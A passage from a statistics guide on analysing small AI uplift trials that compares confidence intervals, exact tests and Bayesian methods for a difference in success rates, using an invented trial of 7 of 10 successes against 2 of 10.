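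Agresti and Caffo averaged coverage over all pairs of true rates, as they had for the Wald interval. The table shows the results for nominal 95% intervals.

| People per arm | Average coverage, Agresti–Caffo | Average coverage, Newcombe | Rate pairs below 93%, Agresti–Caffo | Rate pairs below 93%, Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 20 and 20 | 95.6% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
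| 30 and 30 | 95.4% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 30 and 10 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

With ten people per arm, the Wald interval's coverage was below 93% for 88% of the pairs of true proportions. The better intervals were only slightly wider on average, at 65.4 percentage points for Newcombe's and 67.3 for Agresti and Caffo's, compared with 64.7 for the Wald interval. They contain the true difference more often mainly because they are better positioned.

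Newcombe's interval has average coverage slightly closer to 95%, but its lowest coverage over the 10,000 random combinations of arm sizes and true rates was 86%, while Agresti and Caffo's never fell below 92%. Coverage was poor mainly when the true difference was close to 100 points. Suppose that 96% of people succeed with AI and 4% without it, with ten people per arm. Newcombe's interval then contains the true difference of 92 points in 88% of trials, and Agresti and Caffo's in 96%. They differ because of one result, 9 of 10 against 1 of 10, which occurs in about 8% of trials. Newcombe's upper limit for that result is 91.6 points, just below the true difference.

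Fagerland and colleagues added the Miettinen–Nurminen interval to the comparison. With ten people per arm and a true difference of 20 points, the Miettinen–Nurminen and Newcombe intervals had coverage close to 95%, with some dips below. Agresti and Caffo's interval was slightly conservative, with average coverage of 97%. With 40 people per arm, the three performed almost equally, except that the Miettinen–Nurminen interval could still have coverage below 95% when a rate was close to 0 or 1. All three performed well with arms of unequal size, such as 20 and 10.

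Statisticians have disagreed about the score intervals. Fagerland and colleagues describe a comparison by Santner and others, who advised against the method because its coverage was below the nominal 90% in nearly half of the cases they studied. Newcombe and Nurminen replied that judging intervals by whether their coverage falls below the nominal level favours exact intervals, which guarantee at least that level for every pair of rates. They also noted that the study had tested Mee's version, without Miettinen and Nurminen's correction.

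The dispute is over whether a 95% interval must have at least 95% coverage for every pair of true rates, or whether its coverage may vary around 95% as long as it stays close. All the intervals in this section fail the first standard, but they do well by the second in most situations. The looser standard seems reasonable for describing the likely size of an uplift. It is harder to defend when someone intends to rely on a limit as a guarantee, for example to rule out a dangerous effect.

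Rare success causes the opposite problem, intervals that are wider than they need to be. In the earlier example of an AI system that raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, with ten people per arm, Newcombe's, Agresti and Caffo's, and Miettinen and Nurminen's intervals all contain the true difference in 99.8% of trials, compared with about 70% for the Wald interval. Agresti and Caffo found their interval very conservative in small samples when the two rates averaged less than about 20% or more than about 80%. According to Fagerland and colleagues, coverage near these extremes becomes acceptable at 30 people per arm for Agresti and Caffo's interval and at 40 for Newcombe's.

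### The elliptical interval of 2026

For each hypothesised difference, Miettinen and Nurminen estimate the unknown rates using the pair that best fits the data. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, instead uses the pair that gives the largest standard error, to make the greatest possible allowance for chance.

The name comes from the ellipse formed by the pairs of true rates that a Wilson-style test does not reject, plotted with one arm's rate on each axis. Only the part of the ellipse within the possible range of rates is used. The interval runs from the smallest difference between the two rates in this region to the largest. Mohammed calls it optimal only in the sense that no shorter interval includes the difference for every pair in the region.

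For unequal arms, the solution has six cases. For equal arms it is simple, because the pair with the largest standard error is always symmetric about 50%: (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. Writing d for the observed difference and n for the number of people in each arm, the limits are

[ 2n · d ± z · √( 2n(1 − d²) + z² ) ] / (2n + z²)

For the invented trial, the interval is 6.3 to 77.6 points, almost the same as Mee's, because the observed rates of 70% and 20% are nearly symmetric about 50%.

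The elliptical and Newcombe intervals differ when both rates are low or both are high, because the elliptical interval depends only on the difference between the observed rates. It is −40 to 40 points both for 0 of 10 against 0 of 10 and for 5 of 10 against 5 of 10, while Newcombe's intervals are −28 to 28 and −37 to 37. Twenty failures out of twenty are evidence that success is rare in both arms, which leaves less room for a large difference, but the elliptical method does not use that evidence.

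Mohammed acknowledges that the elliptical interval's coverage can be well above 95%. With 45 people per arm and true rates of 10% in both, its coverage is 99.9%, compared with 96.6% for Newcombe's interval. Enlarging both arms in proportion does not reduce the excess coverage, which depends on the true rates and the ratio of the arm sizes. Over a grid of rates from 25% to 75% with 20 people per arm, Newcombe's interval had the coverage closest to 95% at 90% of the points, and the elliptical interval did at the other 10%.

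Mohammed recommends the method for regulatory decisions and similar uses because it is meant to guarantee that coverage will not fall below the stated level. But the guarantee assumes that the observed difference is normally distributed, and it does not hold in small trials, where it would be most useful. In Mohammed's own calculations with 20 people per arm, the lowest coverage was 93.4%. With ten people per arm and true rates of 70% and 20%, coverage is 93.7%, the same as for the score intervals.

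All the coverage results in the paper are Mohammed's own, and they compare the elliptical interval only with the Wald and Newcombe intervals. The older comparisons by other researchers predate it. Anyone can check the figures by adding up binomial probabilities, but a fuller test would also cover Agresti and Caffo's and Miettinen and Nurminen's intervals, and rates close to zero. Until someone publishes such a test, an uplift trial has little reason to use the elliptical interval for its main result.

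### Choosing and computing an interval

Newcombe's interval is a good default for most uplift trials. Fagerland and colleagues prefer it when each arm has more than 30 people. For smaller arms they prefer an exact interval, but describe the Newcombe and Agresti-Caffo intervals as good alternatives.

Agresti and Caffo's interval is the better choice if nearly everyone may succeed with AI and almost nobody without it. It is also the easiest to calculate by hand or in a spreadsheet. The score intervals suit a report that also gives a chi-squared test, because the interval and the test will agree on whether the difference is significant. Agresti and Caffo's interval usually agrees with that test too. In their calculations with no true effect, the two always agreed when there were ten people per arm and the shared success rate was between 10% and 50%. With 30 per arm and a shared rate of 10%,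 they agreed 97% of the time.

A team should name its method before it sees the data. In the invented trial, the lower limit is 5, 7 or 12 points depending on the formula, so a team that chose afterwards could pick the formula that best suited its argument.

In 2011 Fagerland and colleagues found that few standard software packages offered the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, but software is no longer much of an obstacle. In R, the `BinomDiffCI` function in the *DescTools* package computes all the intervals recommended here for a difference in proportions, and its documentation cites the original papers. The equivalent function in Python is `confint_proportions_2indep`, in the *statsmodels* library.

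| Interval | R (*DescTools*) | Python (*statsmodels*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, one rate | `BinomCI`, method "wilson" | `proportion_confint`, method "wilson" |
| Newcombe | `BinomDiffCI`, method "score" | `confint_proportions_2indep`, method "newcomb" |
| Agresti–Caffo | `BinomDiffCI`, method "ac" | `confint_proportions_2indep`, method "agresti-caffo" |
| Mee | `BinomDiffCI`, method "mee" | `confint_proportions_2indep`, method "score", correction off |
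| Miettinen–Nurminen | `BinomDiffCI`, method "mn" | `confint_proportions_2indep`, method "score" |

The names are easy to confuse because "score" means Newcombe's interval in the R function and Miettinen and Nurminen's in the Python one. R's built-in `prop.test` can also cause confusion, because it gives a version of Wilson's interval for a single rate but the Wald interval for two arms, by default with the continuity correction.

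## Exact tests and exact intervals

The z-test, the Wald interval and the better intervals that replace it all use a normal curve. With twenty participants, an analyst can instead add up the probabilities of the possible results directly. Statisticians call tests and intervals built this way exact. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that the word has at least four meanings in the literature. They use it only for methods that guarantee their error rates. An exact test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis in at most 5% of trials, and an exact 95% interval contains the true difference in at least 95% of trials.

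Several methods meet that standard, and they can give different results. For the invented trial (7 of 10 succeed with AI, 2 of 10 without), one exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and another gives 0.041.

### Fisher's exact test by hand

Ronald Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed. Nine of the twenty people in the invented trial succeeded. If the AI made no difference to anyone, the same nine would have succeeded whichever arm they were in, and random assignment alone put seven of them in the AI arm.

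There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to choose which nine of twenty people succeed, and under the null hypothesis all of them are equally likely. The number of ways that put k successes in the AI arm is C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k). Three results favour the AI at least as strongly as the observed one:

| Successes with AI, without AI | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 120 × 45 = 5,400 | 3.22% |
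| 8 and 1 | 45 × 10 = 450 | 0.27% |
| 9 and 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.01% |

Together they make up 5,860 of the 167,960 ways, so the one-sided p-value is 0.035. A two-sided test also counts results that favour the control arm as strongly. Because the arms are the same size, those results are equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is twice as large, 0.070.

When the arms differ in size, the two tails no longer match, and two conventions exist for combining them. One doubles the one-sided p-value. The other, which R and SAS use by default, adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. If 3 of 3 people succeeded with AI and 0 of 4 without it, doubling gives 0.057 and the software default gives 0.029.

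### Why Fisher's test rejects so rarely

With nine successes in all, the two-sided p-value can take only five values: 0.0001, 0.005, 0.070, 0.37 and 1. A test at the 5% level can therefore reject only when the split is 8 to 1 or 9 to 0. If the AI has no effect, that happens in about 0.5% of the trials that end with nine successes.

Other totals have their own gaps. Averaged over all the totals that could occur with ten people per arm, Fisher's test at the 5% level wrongly rejects in at most 1.3% of trials, whatever success rate the two arms share. The test is therefore very conservative and misses real effects. With true rates of 70% and 20%, it finds a significant difference in only 43% of trials.

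A randomized version of Fisher's test has the strongest mathematical justification. It makes a random draw in borderline cases, so that its error rate is exactly the stated one. Fay and Hunsberger show why researchers don't use it in practice. With 7 of 9 successes in one group and 1 of 6 in the other, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the one-sided 2.5% level 70.3% of the time, so two researchers with identical data would reach opposite conclusions 41.7% of the time.

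### Letting the total vary

In an uplift trial, researchers fix the size of each arm but not the total number of successes. In *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables*, Barnard (1945) proposed a test that accounts for this by considering every possible result, whatever its total. Such tests are called unconditional, unlike Fisher's, which is conditional on the total.

To calculate the p-value, the analyst first decides which of the 121 possible results are at least as extreme as the observed one. For the invented trial, these are the results in which the two counts differ by five or more, in either direction. The analyst then finds the probability of getting one of these results if both arms share a success rate θ. Statisticians call θ a nuisance parameter because it is unknown and not of interest in itself. The analyst tries every possible value of θ and takes the largest probability.

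| Shared success rate θ | Probability of a gap of 5 or more |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |

Above 50%, the probabilities fall again in the same pattern. The p-value is therefore 0.041. It is valid because no shared rate gives such a gap a higher probability.

The p-value from an exact test depends on how the analyst defines "at least as extreme". Barnard (1947) gave an example in which one definition produced a significance level of 0.39% and another produced 0.24%. He thought that difference negligible in practice but warned of somewhat larger ones. Suppose 4 of 10 people succeeded with AI and 0 of 10 without it. If the analyst ranks results by the difference in success rates, this result ties with 7 successes against 3, which is much easier to get by chance, and the p-value is 0.115. If the analyst ranks results by the pooled z statistic,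 4 against 0 counts as more extreme than 7 against 3, and the p-value falls to 0.042.

R. D. Boschloo's test, published in 1970, ranks results by the p-value that Fisher's test gives them. It keeps the guarantee and is never less powerful than Fisher's test. With true rates of 70% and 20%, it rejects in 62% of trials, compared with 43% for Fisher's. For 4 against 0, Boschloo's test also gives a p-value of 0.042. For 7 against 2, all three rankings pick out the same results, so the choice of ranking makes no difference.

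Barnard's own ranking is more elaborate. It starts from the most extreme result and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring result keeps the p-value lowest. Fay and Hunsberger cite a broad comparison that found this ranking the most powerful on average, but it is slow to compute. They suggest a simpler ranking that uses the difference in success rates and breaks ties with the z statistic.

Taking the worst case over every θ can seem excessive when the data make some values very unlikely. Berger and Boos instead search only a very wide confidence interval for θ, then add a small penalty to the p-value to preserve the guarantee. This does not help in the invented trial, because the worst case occurs at a shared rate of 50%, which is close enough to the observed overall rate of 45% to fall inside the interval.

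### The dispute over conditioning

Fisher objected to Barnard's test, and Barnard withdrew it in 1949. Statisticians still argue about it, mainly over whether the total number of successes contains information about the difference between the arms.

Fisher's supporters hold that the total number of successes contains almost no information about the difference between the two rates. In the invented trial, a total of nine would occur 18% of the time if both true rates were 45%, and 21% of the time if they were 70% and 20%. Learning that nine people succeeded therefore hardly helps to decide between no uplift and an uplift of 50 percentage points. If so, possible results with three or fifteen successes are irrelevant to judging this trial. Fay and Hunsberger cite a calculation by Chernoff showing that the total holds little information unless the true rates are very far apart, and that its share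 of the information shrinks as the trial grows.

Random assignment provides another argument for conditioning. If the AI changed nobody's result, chance entered only through the assignment. Of the 184,756 ways to assign ten of the twenty people to the AI arm, 3.5% would have put at least seven of the nine successful people there. This is again Fisher's one-sided p-value. The argument does not require the participants to be a random sample from a population.

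The argument against conditioning on the total is that a test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time over repeats of the trial as designed. The researchers did not fix the total, and a test that treats it as fixed has an error rate of 1.3% and loses power for no benefit that the design requires. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* reports the narrower objection that the total is only approximately uninformative, so conditioning on it loses some information.

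Frank Yates defended Fisher's test in 1984, replying that the complaint about power comes from relying too heavily on fixed thresholds. He argued that researchers should report the p-value and let readers weigh it. According to Fay and Hunsberger, most of the statisticians who discussed his paper, including Barnard, agreed that conditioning was right. More recent reviews have put more weight on power.

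Yates has a point about the invented trial, since p-values of 0.041 and 0.070 indicate nearly the same strength of evidence. But many readers will treat 0.05 as a cutoff whatever the authors advise. For a team that expects this, an unconditional test offers the same guarantee as Fisher's and a much better chance of detecting a real effect.

### The mid-p compromise

The mid-p value is a small change to Fisher's test that removes most of its conservatism. The analyst counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme results. For the invented trial, this is half of 3.22%, plus 0.27% and 0.01%, or 1.9% in total. Doubling gives a two-sided mid-p value of 0.038.

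The mid-p test does not guarantee an error rate of 5% or less for every sample size and success rate, but in practice the rate seldom exceeds 5%. Fay and Hunsberger describe a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and shared success rate, in which the error rate of the mid-p test at the 5% level was typically 5% or less in 90% to 95% of the cases. With ten people per arm, the mid-p test rejects for exactly the same results as Boschloo's test, so its error rate never exceeds 4.2%.

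The table compares the two-sided p-values for the two results discussed so far.

| Test | 7 of 10 against 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mid-p | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Boschloo | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Fisher | 0.070 | 0.087 |

### From a test to an interval

Inverting an exact test gives an exact interval, just as inverting a score test gives a score interval. The null hypothesis is a particular uplift, such as 10 percentage points, and the nuisance parameter is the pair of rates behind it. For each possible uplift, the analyst finds the largest p-value over all pairs of rates that differ by that amount, and keeps the uplift in the interval if that p-value is too large to reject it.

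In 1980 Santner and Snell proposed doing this with two one-sided tests, each at the 2.5% level. For the invented trial, the lower limit is 1.8 percentage points. Among pairs of true rates 1.8 points apart, 50.9% and 49.1% make a gap of five or more successes in favour of the AI most likely, and such a gap would then occur in 2.5% of trials. The upper limit is 82.7 points. Among pairs that far apart, 91.3% and 8.7% make a gap of five or fewer most likely, again with a probability of 2.5%.

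Santner and Snell's interval is often wider than it needs to be because it ranks results by the raw difference, which treats many of them as tied. Chan and Zhang's 1999 method ranks them by a score statistic instead. For 7 against 2, both methods count the same results as extreme and give the same interval. For 4 against 0, only Chan and Zhang's interval excludes zero.

Agresti and Min went a step further in 2001 and inverted a single two-sided test at 5% instead of two one-sided tests at 2.5%. Peer and Azriel describe the result as a significant improvement, and they report that it is the exact interval Fagerland and colleagues recommend. For each hypothesised uplift, the procedure is as follows:

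1. Compute the squared score statistic for every possible result.
2. For each pair of rates with that uplift, add up the probabilities of all results whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.
3. Keep the uplift if the largest of these sums exceeds 5%.

The limits are the lowest and highest uplifts kept, about 4 and 79 points for the invented trial. Most of the gain comes at the upper end. When the hypothesised uplift is 80 points, no result can be far enough above it to count as extreme, so the test can use its whole 5% for results that are too low, whereas two separate one-sided tests would leave half of it unused.

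### What the guarantee costs

Peer and Azriel compared exact and approximate intervals for several small panels. They also looked for the shortest intervals that still guarantee coverage. For a single success rate, an algorithm from 1983 finds the shortest intervals by considering one hypothesised rate at a time. The same approach fails for a difference because the best sets of values can have gaps, so they are not always intervals. With five people per arm and a 90% confidence level, if everyone succeeded in one arm and nobody in the other, the set would include differences of 37 and 40 points but not 38.

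They therefore optimised the intervals for all possible results together, using a commercial solver to minimise total length while keeping coverage at 95% or more for every pair of true rates on a one-point grid. For ten people per arm, the solver found intervals within two minutes whose total length was at most about 1% above the theoretical minimum. Coverage could still fall below 95% between grid points, so they widened each interval slightly. The table shows their figures for nominal 95% intervals with ten people per arm.

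| Interval | Average width (points) | Rate pairs with coverage below 95% | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcombe | 65.4 | 43% | 83.5% |
| Agresti–Caffo | 67.3 | 22% | 90.7% |
| Optimised, widened by half a point at each end | 68.2 | 1% | 94.6% |
| Optimised, widened by one point at each end | 69.2 | 0% | 95.0% |
| Agresti–Min | 70.0 | 1% | 93.6% |

On these figures, intervals with guaranteed coverage are about four or five points wider than Newcombe's. That is a modest increase when someone plans to rely on a limit. The row for Agresti and Min also shows that the guarantee can be lost in computation. Their interval is exact in theory, but the software checked coverage only at rates a tenth of a point apart, and between those rates coverage fell as low as 93.6%.

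Peer and Azriel recommend the version widened by half a point for panels of up to 15 people per arm, and they publish tables of it. On average, it is less than two points narrower than Agresti and Min's interval, but its intervals can contradict one another at different confidence levels. With 8 of 10 successes against 1 of 7, the 90% interval starts at 18.5 points and the 95% interval at 19.5, although raising the confidence level should never raise the lower limit. Such contradictions were rare, at 50 in 9,191 comparisons. Fay and Hunsberger nevertheless advise against minimising length for its own sake because it can produce them. For a single uplift trial, a two-point reduction in width seems too small to justify the trouble.

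### An interval from the difference alone

*A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (Zielinski, 2019) presents an interval that depends only on the observed difference and the sizes of the arms. For a difference of 50 percentage points with ten people per arm, the interval runs from 7.6 to 82.3 points, whether the arms had 7 and 2 successes, 5 and 0, or 10 and 5.

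He regards this as an advantage. In his example, seven experiments with 50 people in one group and 10 in the other all show a difference of 32 points, yet some standard intervals exclude zero for some of the experiments and include it for others. He thinks this could cause misunderstanding. But his interval shares a weakness with the elliptical one: it doesn't account for how rare success was. With no successes in either arm of ten, his interval runs from −43 to 43 points, compared with −28 to 28 for Newcombe's.

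Zielinski's interval is exact only on average. To remove the nuisance parameter, Zielinski averages over all pairs of rates that share a given difference, treating them as equally likely, so coverage for a particular pair can fall below the stated level. With ten people per arm and true rates of 76% and 24%, for example, the 95% interval contains the true difference in only 93.8% of trials.

### When the test and the interval disagree

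A team could report the invented trial as follows: "The difference was 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 74; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.07)." The interval excludes zero, but the test is not significant. Both calculations are correct; the results differ because the methods use different standards. Newcombe's interval is designed for coverage close to 95% on average, while Fisher's test conditions on the total and has an error rate far below 5%.

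Newcombe's interval and Fisher's test commonly give conflicting results in small panels. With ten people per arm and true rates of 70% and 20%, one method rules out a difference of zero and the other does not in 20% of trials.

Software can create the mismatch without the user noticing. R's `fisher.test` and the equivalent SAS option compute the two-sided p-value by one convention and the interval for the odds ratio by the other. The odds ratio is another measure of effect, which equals 1 when the two rates are the same. Fay and Hunsberger also give an example in which matching the conventions does not help. For 7 of 262 against 30 of 494, the p-value for equal rates is 0.04996, just significant. But the test does not reject odds ratios of 0.99 or 1.01, so any unbroken interval that covers all the values not rejected must include 1.

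The remedy is to choose the test and the interval as a pair, and to name both before seeing the data. Three pairings suit small uplift trials:

- Fisher's test, with the two-sided p-value computed by doubling, goes with the melded interval, which Fay and two colleagues designed to agree with it. For the invented trial that interval includes zero, in line with the p-value of 0.07.
- An unconditional exact test goes with the interval from inverting the same test. For the invented trial, ranking by the difference gives p = 0.041 and an interval of 2 to 83 points.
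- Boschloo's test or the mid-p test can accompany Newcombe's interval. They are not built from the same procedure, but with ten people per arm they agree about zero for all 121 possible results. So do the Agresti–Caffo and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals.

The last pairing gives the shortest interval but doesn't guarantee coverage, so it suits a trial meant to describe the likely size of an uplift. Analysts should check that its test and interval agree for the planned arm sizes, which takes a few lines of code. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function (2021)* derives the test and the interval from a single function instead of pairing existing methods.

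Software is available for all of these. The R package *exact2x2* covers Fisher's test with the melded interval, Boschloo's test, mid-p versions and unconditional intervals. Fay and Hunsberger list it as also offering Agresti and Min's interval, although Peer and Azriel could not find R code for that interval and wrote their own. In Python, *SciPy* has `fisher_exact`, `barnard_exact` and `boschloo_exact`, but these functions return only the test, not an interval.

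### One-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only results that favour the AI. Fisher's one-sided p-value for the invented trial is 0.035, so the result is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. The argument for a one-sided test is that a safety team only needs to know whether the AI helps. But AI access can reduce performance, and a team that ran a one-sided test has no proper way to report a significant loss.

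The main danger is that readers may assume a one-sided p-value and a 95% interval printed next to it use the same standard. A one-sided test at 5% allows twice the risk of a false claim of uplift that a two-sided test at 5% does, and it corresponds to a 90% interval. For the invented trial, Santner and Snell's 90% interval runs from 9 to 79 points, compared with 2 to 83 at 95%. A one-sided test at 2.5% would match the 95% interval, and Fisher's p-value of 0.035 is not significant at that level.

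A two-sided p-value can be halved to get a one-sided one if the matching 95% interval is what Fay and Hunsberger call central, meaning that its chance of missing the true difference is at most 2.5% on each side. Santner and Snell's interval and Chan and Zhang's are central. Agresti and Min's is not, because it can put most of the 5% on one side. Suppose 7 of 7 people succeed with AI and 5 of 9 without it. The two-sided exact score test gives p = 0.0496, and the matching interval runs from 0.5 to 74.9 points. Halving the p-value to 0.0248 and claiming uplift at the one-sided 2.5% level would not be valid. The data support the claim only at the 5% level.

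Fay and Hunsberger recommend central intervals as the default, even though they are somewhat wider, because people who find a significant difference nearly always want to say which arm did better. They add that a fair comparison is between a 95% interval of Agresti and Min's type and a 90% central one, since both allow up to a 5% risk of error in a given direction. For the invented trial, the first runs from 4 to 79 points and the second from 9 to 79, so Agresti and Min's interval is no longer the narrower one.

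### The smallest panel that can reach significance

Some trials are too small for a two-sided Fisher's exact test to reject at the 5% level, whatever the result. With three people per arm, the most extreme result is 3 of 3 against 0 of 3. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose which three of the six people succeed, and only one puts all three in the AI arm, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 and the two-sided one is 0.10. With four per arm there are 70 ways, and 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.029. Fisher explained his test with an experiment that also has 70 possible choices, in which a woman had to pick out the four cups of eight that had the milk poured in first.

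With equal arms, Fisher's two-sided test can reach significance at the 5% level only if there are at least four per arm. The stricter threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend requires at least six. An unconditional test can reach the 5% level with three per arm, since it gives 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Santner and Snell's interval for that result runs from 8 to 100 percentage points, so the trial would show that the AI helps but provide almost no information about the size of the effect.

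A panel of the minimum size, four people per arm, can reach significance only if everyone in the AI arm succeeds and everyone in the control arm fails. With true success rates of 70% and 20%, that would happen in 9.8% of trials. Fay and Hunsberger show that with four people in one arm and five in the other, Fisher's one-sided test at 2.5% still rejects only for a perfect result. Adding a fifth control participant would therefore lower the chance of a significant result from 9.8% to 7.9%, because one more person would have to fail.

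An extra success in the AI arm can also raise the p-value of an exact test. In the example of 7 of 7 against 5 of 9, the two-sided p-value was 0.0496. If an eighth person joined the AI arm and also succeeded, the p-value would rise to 0.0510.

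## Bayesian intervals and pooling across tasks

Bayesian methods can give the probability that the AI helped, because they start with a prior distribution over the possible success rates. For two arms and one task, the credible interval is often close to Newcombe's or Agresti and Caffo's interval. Bayesian methods are more useful when participants attempt several tasks, because they can combine the results without assuming that the AI helps equally on all of them.

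### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The analyst's starting view is a probability distribution over the unknown rate, called the prior. For a success rate p, the usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Statisticians call it the uniform prior.

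The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown rate p. For 7 successes among 10 people, the binomial likelihood is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution of the rate given the data.

A beta prior makes the posterior easy to compute, because multiplying the prior by the binomial likelihood only adds their exponents. With x successes among n people, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior. In the invented trial (7 of 10 succeed with AI, 2 of 10 without), uniform priors give Beta(8, 4) for the AI arm and Beta(3, 9) for the control arm.

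A prior works like extra participants. The uniform prior adds one success and one failure to each arm, as Agresti and Caffo's method does, so the posterior means also differ by 41.7 percentage points.

### A credible interval for the difference

The difference between two beta-distributed rates has no simple formula, so analysts usually simulate it:

1. Draw a random rate from Beta(8, 4) for the AI arm.
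2. Draw another from Beta(3, 9) for the control arm.
3. Subtract the second from the first and record the difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

For the invented trial, the 95% credible interval runs from 4 to 73 points, compared with 7 to 74 for Newcombe's interval. Bowyer and colleagues publish Python code that makes 2,000 draws per arm for this procedure, while *Bayesian two-interval test* (2021) uses 100,000. The lower limit has a simulation error of about 1 point with 2,000 draws and about 0.2 points with 100,000.

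The share of draws in which the AI arm has the higher rate estimates the posterior probability that the AI helps. One can also calculate this probability exactly. The AI arm's posterior, Beta(8, 4), is the distribution of the eighth smallest of 11 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the control arm's, Beta(3, 9), is the distribution of the third smallest of another 11. The control rate is higher when at least eight of the ten smallest of all 22 numbers come from the first set. That happens in 9,691 of the 646,646 equally likely ways to choose which ten are smallest, or 1.5%, so the posterior probability that the AI helps is 98.5%.

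Fisher's exact test uses the same kind of counting. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Altham that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. To test for uplift, the equivalent priors add one failure to the AI arm and one success to the control arm. The posterior probability of uplift is then 96.5%, and the remaining 3.5% is Fisher's one-sided p-value.

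### How far the prior moves the answer

The main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half a success and half a failure to each arm. *Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* (2021) also considers a "divergence" prior, Beta(0.75, 0.75), which lies between the two.

With Jeffreys priors, the posterior probability that one rate is higher than the other is approximately one minus the one-sided p-value from the uncorrected chi-squared test, as Howard (1998) noted in *The 2 × 2 table*. In the invented trial, that p-value is 0.012, so the approximation gives 98.8%, compared with an exact probability of 98.9%.

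Unlike these priors, a sceptical prior builds in doubt about the effect itself by making small effects more plausible than large ones. It is usually defined on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and the difference between the two arms is the log odds ratio. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) discusses a prior that gives the log odds ratio and the average log odds of the two arms each a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between about 1/7 and 7, so an odds ratio as large as the 9.3 observed in the invented trial is unlikely under it.

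The table shows posterior means and 95% credible intervals, in percentage points, for the invented trial and a trial ten times as large with the same success rates.

| Prior | 7 of 10 against 2 of 10 | Probability of uplift | 70 of 100 against 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 42 (4 to 73) | 98.5% | 49 (37 to 60) |
| Jeffreys | 45 (7 to 77) | 98.9% | 50 (37 to 61) |
| Sceptical | 27 (−4 to 54) | 95.6% | 46 (34 to 57) |

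With ten people per arm, switching between the uniform and Jeffreys priors changes the estimate by about 4 points. The sceptical prior lowers it by 15 points, and the interval then includes zero. With 100 per arm, all three estimates are within 4 points of one another, and the probability of uplift exceeds 99.99% under each prior. A team with ten people per arm should therefore expect readers to dispute its prior, and should report the result under a more sceptical one.

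### What independent uniform priors assume

Independent uniform priors on the two success rates give their difference a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, so priors that are neutral about each rate are not neutral about the difference. Before seeing any data, the analyst has assumed a 25% chance that the AI changes the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in either direction, and only a 19% chance that the change is less than 10 points.

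The independence assumption is also questionable. Suppose we learned that the control arm's true rate was 10%. Most people would then guess that the task was hard and lower their expectations for the AI arm. Under independent uniform priors, the expected rate in the AI arm stays at 50%, which implies an expected uplift of 40 points. Dablander and colleagues, like Howard before them, recommend dependent priors for this reason.

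R. A. Fisher raised a more general objection in 1956, which was that uniform priors on different scales lead to different results (recounted in Agresti and Hitchcock, 2005). A prior that is flat for the success rate is not flat for the log odds, and the data do not show on which scale the prior should be flat.

The choice of prior matters most for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. With independent uniform priors, the data from the invented trial are 5.4 times as probable if the rates differ as if they are equal, but only 2.9 times as probable with the sceptical prior. The gap can be much wider when success is rare. For a trial with two arms of 100 and no successes in either, Dablander and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor in favour of no difference of 50.75 with uniform priors and 1.40 with the sceptical prior. Uniform priors make large differences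 likely, so finding none counts heavily against a difference.

In a reanalysis of 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the median Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 12.30 with uniform priors and 4.79 with a normal prior on the log odds ratio, but the credible intervals hardly changed. The Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior is a good reason to report an interval instead in an uplift trial.

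### Several tasks in one trial

Suppose a trial includes several tasks. An analyst could estimate the uplift on each task separately, which leaves each estimate imprecise, or combine all the results as though the AI had the same effect everywhere. A hierarchical model is a compromise. For person i on task t, a typical one is

log odds of success = α_t + δ_t · AI_i + u_i

Here α_t describes how easy the task is without AI, AI_i is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the others, and δ_t is the effect of the AI on that task. The model treats the task effects as draws from a common distribution:

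δ_t ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The model estimates the average effect μ and the spread τ along with everything else. If τ is close to zero, the AI helps about equally on every task and the task estimates are nearly the same. If τ is large, each task's estimate stays close to its own result. In between, the model pulls each estimate part of the way towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling or shrinkage.

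The last term, u_i, is a participant random effect with its own distribution, Normal(0, σ²). It accounts for a capable person's tendency to do better on every task. Without it, the model would wrongly treat one person's results as independent. Google's *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutoring systems, used hierarchical regressions because each participant interacted with each system several times.

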